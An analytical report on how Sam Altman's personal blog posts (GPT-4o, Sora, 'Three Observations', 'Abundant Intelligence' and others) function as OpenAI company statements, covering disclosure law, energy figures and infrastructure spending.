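# Sam Altman's personal blog as a channel for OpenAI strategy and announcements

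## The blog, OpenAI's other outlets and what makes a post a company statement

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. According to Brookings' short biography, *Sam Altman*, he co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, and from 2014 to 2019 he was president of Y Combinator, which funds very young startups. He also writes a personal blog. For years it held mostly advice for startup founders, with some appeals for Covid-19 research money and two notes on Helion, a nuclear fusion company he had invested in. Between December 2023 and October 2025 he published nine posts, all but one about OpenAI. Some contained news, including *Sora update #1* (3 October 2025), which announced a change in company policy that would give copyright owners more control over how OpenAI's video app used their characters.

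Altman has mixed company news with personal opinion on his blog since at least 6 April 2022, the day of the research launch of DALL·E 2, an OpenAI tool that makes images from written instructions. In a short post that day, he wrote that "we" had done the launch and that a product might follow in the summer. He also wrote that, for him, DALL·E 2 was the most delightful thing to play with that OpenAI had made so far, and that AI was going to make some jobs "not very relevant". Nothing in the post showed which of these statements OpenAI would stand behind. His later posts have the same mixture, and larger matters depend on which statements are the company's.

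### The posts and their official counterparts

Two of the posts each appeared on the same day as an OpenAI launch page for the same product. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gave the new model's response times, test results, risk scorecard and release schedule, while Altman's post picked out two things he liked about it. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), signed by the Sora team, served the same purpose for the video app. A third post covered the same subject as an OpenAI announcement but matched it less closely. On 23 September 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced five new data center sites with Oracle and SoftBank, within a few hours of an essay in which Altman set out a much bigger, long-run building goal.

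The blog's feed dates posts in universal time. The table uses Pacific time, so three posts appear a day earlier than in the feed. A dash in the table means that OpenAI may or may not have published something similar.

| Date (Pacific) | Title | Subject | Official counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Dec 2023 | What I Wish Someone Had Told Me | Seventeen pieces of general advice | Not applicable |
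| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | Free access to a new model; its voice mode | Yes, an OpenAI launch page the same day |
| Sept 2024 | The Intelligence Age (separate address) | The promise of superintelligence; the need for chips and energy | — |
| 5 Jan 2025 | Reflections | OpenAI's first nine years, Altman's firing in 2023, AGI | — |
| 9 Feb 2025 | Three Observations | The economics of AI and who will benefit | — |
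| 10 June 2025 | The Gentle Singularity | The approach of superintelligence, with dated forecasts | — |
| 8 Sept 2025 | Jakub and Szymon | Tribute to two OpenAI researchers | — |
| 23 Sept 2025 | Abundant Intelligence | The goal of a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure a week | Related news from OpenAI the same day |
| 30 Sept 2025 | Sora 2 | Launch of the video app and its principles | Yes, an OpenAI launch page the same day |
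| 3 Oct 2025 | Sora update #1 | Copyright controls and revenue sharing | — |

In 2023, Altman published his writing on OpenAI's strategy on the company's website. His only post on his own blog that year was the list of advice, which he put up on 21 December. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (Altman, 2023), published on 24 February, set out how the company meant to approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Altman described as AI systems generally smarter than humans. Although Altman had signed it, a critical essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, treated the text as "OpenAI's new statement". That seems fair, since it appeared on OpenAI's website.

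Readers were nearly as quick to treat Altman's posts on his own site as statements from OpenAI. VentureBeat took a passage in the GPT-4o post as evidence that OpenAI's thinking about its purpose had changed. The advice list came out about a month after OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back within a week, and Business Insider's *Sam Altman hints at his chaotic ousting and return as OpenAI CEO* searched even those tips for allusions to the affair.

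"The Intelligence Age" is the exception in the table. The technology writer M.G. Siegler recalled in *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations* that it had looked like an official OpenAI post but sat on a special address of Altman's site. When the essay came out, Siegler had asked in *An AI Call to Arms* why it appeared at that moment. He considered a recent model launch, a funding round of more than $6 billion and the backlash such a round might bring. He thought the most likely reason was the United Nations debate opening that day, and that the essay was meant to ask governments for help with power and other infrastructure. Siegler was guessing from the essay's timing and content, but nearly all the motives he considered were OpenAI's, and only one (that Altman had some time on his hands) was purely personal.

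Altman used X, formerly Twitter, to post short notices and point people to longer texts. He announced ChatGPT there on 30 November 2022, in what the programmer Simon Willison later called a "low key announcement thread", and he also shared the 2023 advice list there.

By November 2026, the blog's feed held only one post from after October 2025, an untitled one dated 10 April 2026, which Altman wrote after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. Much of it is personal, but Altman (2026) also wrote that OpenAI was "now a major platform, not a scrappy startup" and had to operate more predictably. In the same year, OpenAI published a statement of principles that TechRadar described as "very deliberately credited to Sam Altman". Like the blog, a company document under Altman's name makes it hard to tell his own views from OpenAI's.

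### The Netflix case

A similar case has come up in American securities law. On 3 July 2012, Netflix chief executive Reed Hastings wrote on his personal Facebook page that the service's monthly viewing had passed one billion hours for the first time in June. Netflix did not issue a press release about it or file anything with the regulator. Its shares had been rising since the market opened that day, and they went from $70.45 at the time of the post to $81.72 at the close of the next trading day.

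The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013) investigated whether Hastings and Netflix had broken Regulation FD, the fair-disclosure rule, which bars a public company from giving important unpublished information to analysts or shareholders who are likely to trade on it before the general public. The commission decided against enforcement and instead published a report on the principle. A company satisfies the rule if it uses a "recognized channel of distribution". Whether a channel is recognized depends on what the company has done to alert the market to it and how much investors use it.

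Investors had not been told to watch Hastings's page for company news. Neither he nor Netflix had announced company figures there before, and Netflix had consistently directed the public to its own website, blog and social media accounts. Hastings posted without asking the chief financial officer or the legal and investor relations departments for input. He had more than 200,000 subscribers, including analysts, shareholders and reporters, but in the SEC's view a large following does not make up for a lack of notice. It said a personal page is "unlikely to qualify" without such notice, because investors would otherwise have to monitor an ever-growing number of places for news.

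By that standard, the press attention to Altman's blog would not have been enough to make it a recognized channel. OpenAI would also have had to tell people in advance that company news would appear there.

The standard did not bind OpenAI, because Regulation FD covers public companies and OpenAI had no listed shares from 2023 to 2025. Altman could therefore announce an enormous construction goal on his blog, and promise to explain the financing later in the year, without asking whether every investor had an equal chance to read the post.

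This may change if OpenAI goes public. In June 2026 the company announced in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it had recently submitted a draft of the registration document a firm needs before it can sell shares to the public. It had not decided on timing and warned that "it may be a while". The notice appeared on the company's site under the byline "OpenAI" and ended with a paragraph of securities-law language. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman published a separate statement of his vision for the company at around the same time. In September he ruled out a 2026 listing, according to Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported the latest expected window, the first half of 2027.

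A confidential draft does not make a company public, so in early December 2026 the rule still did not apply to OpenAI. Once OpenAI lists, Altman could still announce important news on the blog, but the company would first have to tell investors to look there.

### Five tests for a reader

The SEC wanted to know whether investors would find the news, but readers of Altman's blog face the broader question of whether OpenAI stands behind a given sentence. In this report, a "company statement" is one made on OpenAI's behalf that outsiders may reasonably hold the company to. Five questions help identify such statements.

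- Who is "we"? When Altman wrote "We are launching a new app called Sora", he could only have meant OpenAI. In "The Gentle Singularity" he wrote of "the whole industry, not just OpenAI", which spreads the claim over his competitors as well. Elsewhere "we" is simply humanity, as when he predicted that we will still fall in love and hike in nature.
- Is the matter one that only the company can decide? OpenAI alone sets the rules of its products and chooses whether to keep a service running. Anyone may have a view on what the world will look like in 2035, and a chief executive's view, however well informed, decides nothing.
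- Did staff review the text? If colleagues read a draft and let a claim stand, it is harder to put the claim down to one man's enthusiasm. It matters which colleagues they were, since a researcher checks different things from a lawyer.
- Did the company repeat it? A launch page with the same content settles the question for whatever the two texts share. It settles nothing for the remainder: Altman's pledge to discontinue Sora if most users did not feel their lives were better for using it, and OpenAI could not fix that, is in his post and missing from the launch page.
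- Did it appear anywhere else? If the blog was the only outlet, there are two possibilities. Either Altman was giving a private opinion, or the post was itself the company's announcement and readers had nothing else to go by.

The first two questions should count most. A chief executive who writes "we are going to" about something only his company can do has in practice spoken for the company, even if no press officer saw the draft and the company's site has no matching page. The change of copyright policy therefore counts as a company statement, even though it appeared on a personal blog. Company review and a matching page are supporting evidence, most useful when the wording is vague.

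The questions apply to individual sentences, and a single post will often contain both kinds. A statement can also express OpenAI's position without committing the company to much. "We want to create a factory", from "Abundant Intelligence", states a company goal, but without a contract, money or a date behind it, that goal is only an aspiration.

### "Three Observations" and the Microsoft footnote

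On the afternoon of the 2025 Super Bowl, Altman published "Three Observations", an essay on why AI gets cheaper and more valuable as spending on it grows, and on what might keep the gains from going to a few people. Siegler wrote the next day that it seemed to be a personal post, "but it also sort of reads like an official OpenAI blog post" with the company's talking points in it. He also wondered whether Altman was just writing notes to clarify his own thinking, and advised him to "figure out one place to post and stick to that". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) instead took the essay as an account of how "his company intends to" bring AGI to everyone on Earth.

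Much in the text supports them. Its first sentence states OpenAI's mission in the first person plural, and at the end Altman thanked three OpenAI researchers, Josh Achiam, Boaz Barak and Aleksander Madry, for reviewing drafts. That is more than Hastings did before his Facebook post. It is still less than corporate approval, since Altman thanked nobody from the legal or communications staff, and the three may well have commented as expert colleagues, not on the company's behalf.

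The stronger evidence is a footnote to the word AGI, where Altman wrote that "we do not intend to alter or interpret the definitions and processes" governing OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, its main partner. He called the footnote silly and said he wrote it to preempt journalists looking for clicks.

The term "AGI" had consequences under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. According to OpenAI's public description of its structure at the time, its board would determine when the company had reached AGI, and a system that qualified would be excluded from Microsoft's license and other commercial terms. Microsoft could therefore have lost its rights to OpenAI's most valuable work if the board declared AGI. In the body of the essay, Altman wrote that systems pointing toward AGI were "coming into view" and defined the term loosely, as a system able to handle increasingly complex problems at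 human level in many fields. OpenAI's charter has a more demanding definition, which requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A reader comparing the essay with the contract could have wondered whether Altman had changed the threshold for AGI.

Only a party to the agreement can usefully give assurances about how it reads the agreement, so the "we" in the footnote has to be OpenAI. That makes the footnote a company statement by the first two tests. In it, OpenAI tells Microsoft, and anyone else with a stake in the contract, that the definition in the body of the essay has no official force. The predictions about 2035 are not official in any useful sense either. The passages on policy fall somewhere between official and unofficial. When Altman wrote that "many of us expect to need to" give people more control over AI, including by open-sourcing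 more, he was reporting an opinion common among his colleagues but not announcing a decision.

### "Reflections" and the Bloomberg interview

By contrast, "Reflections", published five weeks earlier, looks personal on the surface. Altman introduced it as "some personal thoughts", and long stretches of it fit that description. He described learning on a video call in a Las Vegas hotel room that the board had fired him, and he called the episode a failure of governance by well-meaning people, himself included. In a long footnote, he thanked two friends, the investor Ron Conway and the Airbnb founder Brian Chesky, for helping him through the following days.

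In the post's last lines, Altman thanked Josh Tyrangiel, who had interviewed him for Bloomberg, "for sort of prompting this". Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman offers clues about where OpenAI is headed* cites Bloomberg's account that OpenAI's public relations team had suggested the interview so that Altman could review the past two years and "clarify a few things". That makes the essay hard to read as purely private writing, but it doesn't show that the press staff asked for the post, edited it or saw it beforehand, and Altman's "sort of" suggests something more casual. According to Fast Company Middle East, the departure of senior people was perhaps the second big issue OpenAI had hoped to address in the interview. Altman also addressed it in the post, explaining that fast-growing companies lose staff at each new stage.

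Calling the blog "personal" therefore doesn't establish whether Altman is speaking for OpenAI, and each sentence has to be judged separately. His account of the firing is his own, written in the first person and from memory. The claim that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI" is a company statement, though one with no deadline or product attached, because it is about what OpenAI as an organization knows and its chief executive made it while describing "the progress of our company". He also wrote that ChatGPT had gone from about 100 million weekly users to more than 300 million. Hastings's 2012 figure was for hours viewed rather than users, but it too measured how much a product was used and appeared on the chief executive's own page. At a listed company, the lawyers would have wanted to see Altman's number before he posted it if it was new and mattered to investors.

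## Product announcements, policy changes and a figure for energy use

Altman sometimes used his blog to comment on product news that OpenAI was publishing elsewhere, but on at least two occasions he released the news on the blog itself. In June 2025, he disclosed in parentheses in an essay about superintelligence how much energy ChatGPT uses to answer a question. In October 2025, he announced a change in Sora's copyright policy.

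### Free access "without ads"

Altman's GPT-4o post of 13 May 2024 is commentary on an announcement that appeared on OpenAI's site. He highlighted two things "from our announcement today". One was the voice mode, which he called the best computer interface he had ever used. The other was that people could use the new model, which he considered the world's best, for free and "without ads or anything like that".

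Twenty months later, OpenAI decided to show ads. In OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published on 16 January, the executive Fidji Simo wrote that tests would start within weeks for adults in the United States on the free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) called this "a major shift for the company". The tests began on 9 February. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

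Altman's sentence reads more like a description than a promise. He was proud of what OpenAI had just released, but he didn't say how long it would stay free of ads. In January 2026, Simo made a promise that someone could still hold OpenAI to in 2030: "We'll always offer a way to not see ads in ChatGPT".

Still, the post gave readers some reason to expect no ads. Altman presented free access as a key part of OpenAI's mission and explained how the company would pay for it: "We are a business and will find plenty of things to charge for". A reader in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that paying customers would support the free ones. OpenAI has kept the free tier but now pays for it partly with ads, which by the end of August 2026 were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026)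 also describes an ad-free option for free users who accept fewer messages a day.

When the ads arrived, much of the press ignored the blog post and quoted Altman's remark at Harvard that ads were a "last resort". The remark suited the coverage better because it concerned what OpenAI might do later. PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users* (2026) reported that Altman posted about the tests on X. He did not write about them on his blog.

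### Four days of Sora

OpenAI launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025, by invitation and only in the United States and Canada. Users could generate videos of up to ten seconds and share them in a feed much like TikTok's. OpenAI had chosen an opt-out policy for copyrighted characters. The animation news site Cartoon Brew explained that studios and artists had to ask OpenAI to block their characters, or file a takedown request once the characters had appeared.

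In his launch post that morning, Altman wrote that the app could become addictive, that people might use it for bullying, and that AI video could end with everybody stuck in a feed of "slop" tuned to hold their attention. The post did not mention copyrighted characters. He listed four principles for OpenAI: aim for users' long-term satisfaction, let them steer their own feeds, put creation first, and help them reach their goals, even if they "truly just" wanted "to doom scroll and be angry". The first principle included the pledge to discontinue Sora if it failed its users, who were to judge it by looking back on the past six months.

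Characters from *South Park*, *Dragon Ball Z*, *Rick and Morty* and *SpongeBob SquarePants* quickly filled the app. According to Cartoon Brew, talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out, and legal experts predicted lawsuits if the policy did not change.

On 3 October, three days after his launch post, Altman published "Sora update #1". He wrote that OpenAI would "give rightsholders more granular control over generation of characters", in a way "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", which required a real person's agreement before Sora could put them in a video. Rightsholders would be able to bar their characters altogether. He also wrote that users were making much more video than OpenAI had expected, and that the company would "have to somehow make money" from it. It planned to try sharing some of that money with rightsholders who let people use their characters.

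Altman was firmer about control than about money. He wrote that OpenAI "will give" owners control, but that it was only "going to try" a revenue share. He planned to start "very soon" and expected to work out the details by trial and error. Opt-in and opt-out systems differ in how they treat a character whose owner has never contacted OpenAI, and his phrase "similar to" opt-in leaves that treatment unclear.

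Reuters reported the post as company news. Its story, carried by Free Malaysia Today as *OpenAI to boost content owners’ control for Sora AI video app*, opens by saying that OpenAI "will soon introduce controls" and "plans to share revenue", which preserves Altman's distinction between the two changes. For both, Reuters cited his blog and no other statement from OpenAI. This was fair, since only OpenAI sets Sora's rules. Later accounts were less exact. By the end of the month, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025) reported Altman as saying that Sora would switch to an "opt-in" framework, which is more than he had written.

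The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, objected to requiring copyright owners to do anything. It said of OpenAI that preventing infringement "remains their responsibility—not rightsholders’". On that view, better controls would help, but OpenAI would still be liable for whatever got past them. Altman had already warned that some "edge cases" would get through.

Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, suspected that OpenAI had staged the controversy. *After successful Sora PR, Sam Altman switches from opt out*, published by Chat GPT Is Eating the World, called the reversal "predictable" and said that OpenAI's high-profile launches came with "what appears to be highly orchestrated gaslighting to maximize the media coverage". OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, laughed off the suggestion when Bloomberg Law asked him about it. He said it was "absolutely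 not a press stunt" and that he would have run one differently. He described a deliberate process in which OpenAI consulted rights holders before and after the release.

Lee inferred a plan from a pattern of launches, with no document or insider to back it up. OpenAI's quick retreat is consistent with a publicity stunt, but also with having misjudged the reaction. If, as Chang said in OpenAI's defense, the company had talked to rights holders beforehand and its lawyers work inside the product teams, it almost certainly knew that studios might object. It was already defending several copyright suits. OpenAI probably knew it was taking a legal risk but underestimated how much trouble would follow.

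### What became of the promises

OpenAI seems to have kept the promise of more control. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* lists updated copyright controls among Altman's efforts to calm Hollywood. Disney, which had opted out in the first week, agreed in December 2025 to license more than 200 characters for Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The companies expected Sora to start generating Disney videos in early 2026, according to the announcement reprinted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app*.

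There is no sign that OpenAI ever paid rights holders a share of Sora's revenue. The Disney license isn't an example, because the deal was entirely in stock warrants (rights to buy shares), with no cash licensing fee, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). The deal also fell through before any money changed hands, according to a source cited in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

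It fell through because OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora. The app and website shut on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for the version that outside developers could build on. Altman had pledged to discontinue the service under certain conditions, and OpenAI discontinued it within seven months, but for reasons unrelated to those conditions.

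OpenAI blamed a shortage of compute, the chips and data centers it needs to train and run its models. Altman said in an interview that the company had to concentrate on its next generation of models and agents, and added, according to TheWrap, "It's always about compute." Sora was also doing badly. Axios cited a report that downloads had fallen 45% by January. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* relayed the Wall Street Journal's findings that the app cost about $1 million a day to run and that its users had dropped from around a million to around 500,000. Some people inside OpenAI worried that the low-quality videos could damage the brand.

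That last worry is fairly close to the "slop feed" Altman had feared, but it concerned harm to OpenAI, whereas his pledge concerned harm to users. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, had a headline saying that OpenAI killed Sora "for the same reason", but she too attributed the closure to compute. The dates also rule out the pledge as the reason. OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March, six days before the first users could have looked back on six months of Sora, so it neither kept nor broke the pledge.

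After OpenAI closed the Sora app, civil society groups complained that people already harmed by its videos had no redress (Field, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*).

Altman numbered his October post as though more would follow, but no "Sora update #2" appeared on the blog. OpenAI announced the shutdown through a staff meeting, a spokesperson and social media. The shutdown may not be permanent, since The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October 2026 that the company intended to bring Sora back.

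### 0.34 watt-hours

In "The Gentle Singularity", published on 10 June 2025, Altman predicted that the cost of intelligence would eventually fall to near the cost of electricity. He added that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, as much as an efficient lightbulb uses in a couple of minutes, and about 0.000085 gallons of water, or a fifteenth of a teaspoon. He gave no source or method for either number.

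Only OpenAI could measure ChatGPT's energy and water use, and the press treated Altman's numbers as a disclosure by the company. Sherwood News' *Here's how much power and water ChatGPT might be using per month* welcomed "hard numbers, right from the CEO’s blog". BGR's *How Much Energy Does Each ChatGPT Prompt Really Use?* compared them with figures released by Google, but noted that Altman had not said how he got his. Peters's report for The Verge, *Sam Altman claims an average ChatGPT query uses ‘roughly one fifteenth’*, called the water figure an "unsourced statistic".

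Both numbers were far below the ones in circulation. The commonly quoted energy figure was 3 watt-hours per query, about nine times Altman's. For water, Mora's *Sam Altman Claims ChatGPT’s Water and Energy Consumption Is Negligible* cited a University of California estimate that GPT-4 used 519 milliliters to write a 100-word email. Altman's figure comes to 0.32 milliliters, some 1,600 times less. Part of that gap may reflect what each estimate counts. According to 24matins' *L'empreinte hydrique de ChatGPT pourrait être très différente selon les calculs* (2026), estimates differ mainly because some include only the water that cools data centers, while others add the water used to generate their electricity.

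At Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours each, a billion queries a day would use 340 megawatt-hours, an average of about 14 megawatts. ChatGPT reportedly handled a billion messages a day when it had 300 million users. It had 800 million weekly users by June 2025 and 1.2 billion by October 2026. If the number of messages per user stayed the same, the average would have been about 38 megawatts in mid-2025 and 57 in late 2026. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing power in 2025, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Capacity isn't the same as average use, but 38 megawatts is 2% of it. So even if Altman's figure is exactly right, it probably covers a small part of OpenAI's electricity use, most of which would go on training, research and heavier products.

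Experts who spoke to Wired said that the number didn't mean much without more context, as the extract in SEJ's *How Much Energy Does AI Use?* shows. David Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, was glad to have "a real number" but listed what he would need to know before using it:

- whether a query is one exchange or a whole conversation, and whether the average includes images and uploaded documents
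- which model Altman meant, and over what period
- whether the total includes training, and supporting systems such as storage, networking and cooling
- where the water figure applies, and whether it includes water used in power generation

He hoped for more official metrics, "not just a blog post from the CEO".

The research group Epoch AI had reached nearly the same energy figure four months before Altman, without any data from OpenAI. It assumed that a typical answer is 500 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a language model writes in) and that GPT-4o uses 100 billion parameters per token. Each parameter takes two arithmetic operations per token, so an answer needs 2 × 100 billion × 500 operations, or 10¹⁴. An Nvidia H100 chip can do almost 10¹⁵ operations a second. Epoch AI assumed that it runs at a tenth of that speed in practice, so an answer takes about one second of chip time.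 Including its share of the power used by the server and the building, a chip draws up to 1,500 watts, and perhaps 70% of that on average. One second at 1,050 watts is about 0.3 watt-hours. The older estimate of 3 watt-hours was based on much longer answers and less efficient chips.

This makes Altman's figure plausible for an ordinary typed question. Whether it is right for the "average query" depends on which queries he included. Epoch AI calculated that a question with a 200-page document attached would use almost 40 watt-hours. If one query in a hundred used that much and the rest used 0.3 watt-hours, the mean would be about 0.7, twice Altman's figure.

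Google's researchers avoided this problem by reporting a median. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (August 2025) reports that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 of that, the servers' ordinary processors and memory used 0.06, and other parts of the system used the rest. A narrower method in common use gave only 0.10 for the same prompt. Altman gave no method, so outsiders cannot tell whether his 0.34 was a narrow count. If it was, and if OpenAI's data centers are like Google's, the full figure would be about 0.8.

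Later work has mostly supported the figure's rough size. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a study by Microsoft researchers in the journal Joule, estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours for large models running efficiently at scale, with the middle half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60. Microsoft has an interest in the answer because it is OpenAI's partner and runs data centers, but the result agrees with Epoch AI's.

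OpenAI does not seem to have explained the figure since, or to have published a newer one. The closest it has come is *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025), a page for teachers and students last updated in June 2026. There OpenAI dismissed the 3 watt-hour claim as often based on "speculation and outdated assumptions" and answered it with "independent analysis". It is odd for OpenAI to rely on independent analysis when it could measure its own energy use.

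Altman returned to the water question in September 2026, on the podcast *Sources*. He said that about 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one California almond, but admitted the number might not be exact, according to Kanchwala in *Sam Altman Defends ChatGPT's Water Use*. At the rate he gave in 2025, 38,000 queries would use about 12 liters, which is also a common estimate for an almond, so he was probably reusing the old figure. ChatGPT's models had changed a good deal in those fifteen months, and there is no reason to think their water use had stayed the same.

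## The argument for more spending and the goal of a gigawatt a week

OpenAI plans to spend far more on compute than it earns. Altman gave a reason on his blog in "Three Observations" (9 February 2025). In a later post, "Abundant Intelligence" (23 September 2025), he set a target of adding a gigawatt of data center capacity every week. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly what a typical nuclear power plant generates.

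### Three premises and a conclusion

In the February essay, Altman (2025) made three claims about the economics of AI:

1. The intelligence of a model is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it, chiefly computing power and data.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
3. The social and economic value of each equal step in intelligence is "super-exponential in nature".

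From the third he concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

The first claim, that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, would on its own be a reason to stop increasing spending. If I is intelligence, R is resources and k is a constant, then I = k ln R, or equivalently R = e^(I/k). Each equal gain in intelligence therefore multiplies the resources required by the same factor. If one gain requires ten times the resources, three require a thousand times. Further spending pays off only if the value of intelligence grows at least as fast as e^(I/k).

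The argument therefore depends on the third claim. Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes any exponential, whatever k is, so if Altman is right, each more expensive step pays for itself after some point. Doubling spending would eventually more than double the value, later more than quadruple it, and so on. That is a very strong claim, and the essay doesn't show where that point lies or that AI has passed it.

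The first claim has the best evidence. Researchers have found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute and data grow over many orders of magnitude. But this error is not the same as intelligence, which has no agreed unit. Gardizy (2025), in *Sam Altman Wants 250 Gigawatts of Power. Is That Possible?*, saw limits to scaling in the fact that GPT-5 improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. The smaller improvement would be evidence against a logarithmic law only if resources had grown by the same multiple each time. Much stronger models have also come out since.

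A result from OpenAI itself is harder to reconcile with the first claim. In *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), finance chief Sarah Friar reported that better handling of context and earlier reasoning had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a public set of puzzles, from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model itself had not changed, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. Some gains evidently come from better engineering around a model, with no increase in resources.

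Altman supported the second claim by saying that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI's list prices per million tokens fell much less.

| Model | Date of price | Input | Output | Fall from GPT-4 (input, output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 | — |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $15 | 6-fold, 4-fold |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | 200-fold, 100-fold |
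| GPT-4o, updated version | August 2024 | $2.50 | $10 | 12-fold, 6-fold |

The figure of 150 is halfway between the two price falls for GPT-4o mini, so Altman probably had that smaller model in mind. At tenfold a year, prices should have fallen about 15-fold in the fourteen months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but they fell only four- to sixfold. The fall from GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini was much more than the tenfold rate predicts. GPT-4o mini was also close enough to GPT-4 to count as "a given level of AI". It scored a little lower on a standard exam of general knowledge, but people comparing chat answers tended to prefer it. Altman's example therefore supports his claim if GPT-4o mini replaces GPT-4o.

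Prices have kept falling since, but unevenly. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. Even after the cut, Luna cost $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, more than GPT-4o mini had two years earlier. Customers were getting a much better model for the money, which is what Altman's claim is about, but OpenAI's lowest prices had not fallen. Friar also warned against judging cost by tokens at all, because a cheap model that needs several attempts can cost more than an expensive one that succeeds the first time.

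Falling prices are also a problem for whoever pays for the data centers. If the price of a given level of AI drops tenfold in a year, OpenAI has to sell ten times as much of it to earn the same revenue, or sell something better. Altman wrote that there would be "much more" use but gave no estimate.

Altman gave no data for the third claim. The claim is also about value to society as a whole, but OpenAI can repay its investors only from the share of that value it collects. His own comparison is discouraging for them, because he wrote that AI might turn out like the transistor, whose benefits spread to almost everyone, and that "we don't think much about transistors, or transistor companies". An investor could accept all three claims and still expect most of the gains to go to OpenAI's customers.

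### "Abundant Intelligence"

Seven months later, Altman turned this argument into a goal for OpenAI, which wanted to create a "factory" that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure each week. He wrote that this would be extremely difficult, take years and require new ideas in everything from chips to robotics. He didn't give a target year, site or price. With 10 gigawatts, he wrote, AI could maybe figure out how to cure cancer or how to give every student on earth a personal tutor, but with too little compute "we'll have to choose" between them. He gave no calculations to support either example.

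Altman also promised in the post that OpenAI would talk about its plans and partners over the next couple of months, and about the financing "later this year". He wrote that the company had "some interesting new ideas" about financing, since more compute was "the literal key to increasing revenue".

*Will OpenAI really build 60 football fields worth of AI infrastructure* called Altman's post "light on details" and said it was unclear whether he meant a literal factory in which robots would assemble chips. Some of the post's content was not new. Five weeks earlier, Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Expects to Spend ‘Trillions’ on Infrastructure* (2025) had reported that he told a group of journalists to expect "trillions of dollars" of spending on data centers, and that OpenAI was working on a new way to pay for it.

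OpenAI published firmer plans on its own site that week. On 22 September, OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent with the chipmaker Nvidia for at least 10 gigawatts of data centers. Nvidia "intends to invest up to $100 billion" in stages as each gigawatt comes into use, with the first due in the second half of 2026. The two companies still had to settle the details. On 23 September, OpenAI announced five new sites for Stargate, its data center program with Oracle and SoftBank. It said the sites brought Stargate's planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts, at a cost of more than $400 billion over three years. Both announcements quote Altman, but neither includes his goal of a gigawatt a week. The factory described in his blog post would produce 10 gigawatts, the minimum in the Nvidia deal, every ten weeks.

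Altman did put the goal to his staff that same day, in a Slack message that *I met Sam Altman in Texas* (Goldman, 2025) quoted from Alex Heath's newsletter *Sources*. He set an "audacious long-term goal" of 250 gigawatts by 2033. He thought that in several years OpenAI might be adding "something like a gigawatt per week", though it would have to "completely reimagine how we build compute". He also announced a team to do this under Peter Hoeschele and wrote that doing it right "will cost trillions".

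The message is good evidence that the blog post described company strategy, because Altman was telling employees the same thing and reorganizing them around it. The blog post left out the total, the date and the trillions.

### What a gigawatt a week would cost

A gigawatt of AI data center cost about $50 billion in 2025, chips included. At that price, building a gigawatt a week would cost $2.6 trillion a year, when the annual output of the United States was around $30 trillion. Altman later said he hoped to bring the price down to about $20 billion per gigawatt, which would reduce the yearly cost to just over $1 trillion. Gardizy put the cost of the internal goal of 250 gigawatts at $12.5 trillion and called the goal obviously "aspirational".

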